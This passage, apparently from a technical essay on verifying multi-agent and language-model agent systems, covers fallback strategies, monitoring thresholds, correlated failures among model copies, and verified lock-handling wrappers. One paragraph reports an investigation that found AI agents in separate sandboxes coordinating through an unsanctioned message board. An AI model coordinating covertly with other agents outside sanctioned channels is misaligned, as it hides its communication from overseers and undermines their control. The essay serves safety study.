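If a model keeps failing the test, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest building a new model or switching to a default plan, such as the strategy with the best worst case. After switching to that strategy, the system can guarantee the worst-case value of the state it has reached, which may be much lower than that of the starting state. A goal such as "always safe" may already have failed.

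A statistical test usually needs several deviations before it rejects a model, but a single deviation may cause an accident. For the robot that carries a load with a partner, the partner's first sudden release is the first evidence against the prediction, and it is already the accident. A late alarm is less serious for a radio that can resend messages, because it only causes a delay.

Early mistakes can also have less visible effects. Albrecht and colleagues had agents play 78 small games with different initial beliefs about the other player. The true behaviour was always among the agents' hypotheses, and they often identified it within three to five rounds. Even so, the initial beliefs could significantly change long-run payoffs, because they affected the agents' first few actions, and the other player adapted to those. Agents that planned far enough ahead could often recover, but such planning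 quickly requires too much computation.

A system therefore has to switch to its fallback while the fallback can still work. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents a PATL model of a suborbital rocket, built from flight data. The framework monitors the flight and can shut down the engine when the rocket exceeds a safety threshold. A rocket keeps moving after its engine shuts down, so the threshold has to trigger shutdown while the rocket would still land in a permitted area.

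The same reasoning applies to a floor against every opponent. From the first step, the system must avoid every action after which the fallback could no longer meet the floor. If safety must be certain, this means restricting play to the safe joint actions described earlier. The system is then safe even if the monitor never raises an alarm, and the monitor serves mainly to improve performance when the prediction is wrong.

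### Agents built on language models

Many AI agents now consist of a language model that reads text and decides which tools to use. Their logs are plentiful but hard to turn into a prediction, because the same text rarely occurs twice. A designer has to group situations into states, such as "another agent asks for the lock on a file", and count what happens in each group. The frequencies then depend on the mix of situations within each group. Suppose an agent releases the lock after 95% of detailed requests and 60% of terse ones. If nine in ten logged requests were detailed, the logs give a frequency of about 0.92. If nine in ten requests in a new system are terse, the frequency falls to about 0.64, even though the agent hasn't changed.

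Designers can use simulated agents to collect as many observations as they want, including of situations missing from the logs. But more simulation only gives a more precise estimate of how the simulated agents behave. If they behave differently from the real agents, the resulting error remains, as it did for Carroll and colleagues' cooking agents.

An update to an agent's underlying model can make records of its past behavior irrelevant. Three hundred faultless trials of the old version put no bound on the new version's failure rate unless the designer has some reason to think the two are similar. As a precaution, the designer can give the new version the logged situations and compare its actions with those of the old version. This tests only situations that the old version encountered, and the new version may lead the system into others.

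Copies of the same model raise a further difficulty, because they may make the same mistakes. If two agents each fail with probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two agents each fail with probability $p=0.1$, both fail with probability 0.01 when their failures are independent and 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated. Having the second agent check the first one's work therefore reduces the failure rate tenfold if the failures are independent, but has no effect if they are perfectly correlated. pATL can express this difference because it uses a prediction of the group's joint behaviour, which the designer has to estimate from records of the agents acting together.

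Correlation also makes logs less informative. If each pair of $n$ observations has correlation $\rho$, their average is about as precise as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent observations. At a correlation of 0.1, logs from 738 copies are about as informative as ten independent observations.

Correlation helps with other goals, such as picking the same channel, so a designer can't treat either independence or perfect correlation as the cautious assumption for every goal.

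Running agents separately doesn't ensure that they act independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. A prediction that treated those agents as independent would have been wrong.

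Language-model agents also make predictions about each other. *Trilemma* (2026) studies agents that each act for one employee and may have to keep that person's secrets. Another language model read the agents' records, including their reasoning, from 82 runs. In 62 of them, one data scientist's agent considered whether the other data scientist also didn't want to work with a certain colleague, usually reasoning from its own employee's secret. The quoted examples suggest that both employees shared this reluctance, so the guess was reasonable there. An agent that predicts others from its own case will do worse when their aims differ from its own.

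In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a broader use of verification called "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model has to include other agents. If it leaves their actions open, the proof gives a worst-case guarantee over those actions. Assigning probabilities to the actions instead gives a guarantee against predicted opponents, which depends on the same kind of evidence as any other prediction.

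A language model is too large to serve as a module in a scheme like the one for PATL, but the software around it can be small enough. Suppose a small program handles an agent's requests to release a shared lock. It gives two seconds' warning before passing on a request, and it releases the lock after a minute even without one. An engineer can verify this program while assuming that the language model may request anything at any time. Neighbouring agents can then rely on the warning and the time limit, even after a model update or when several copies of the model make the same mistake. The guarantee holds only while the agent cannot reach the lock any other way.
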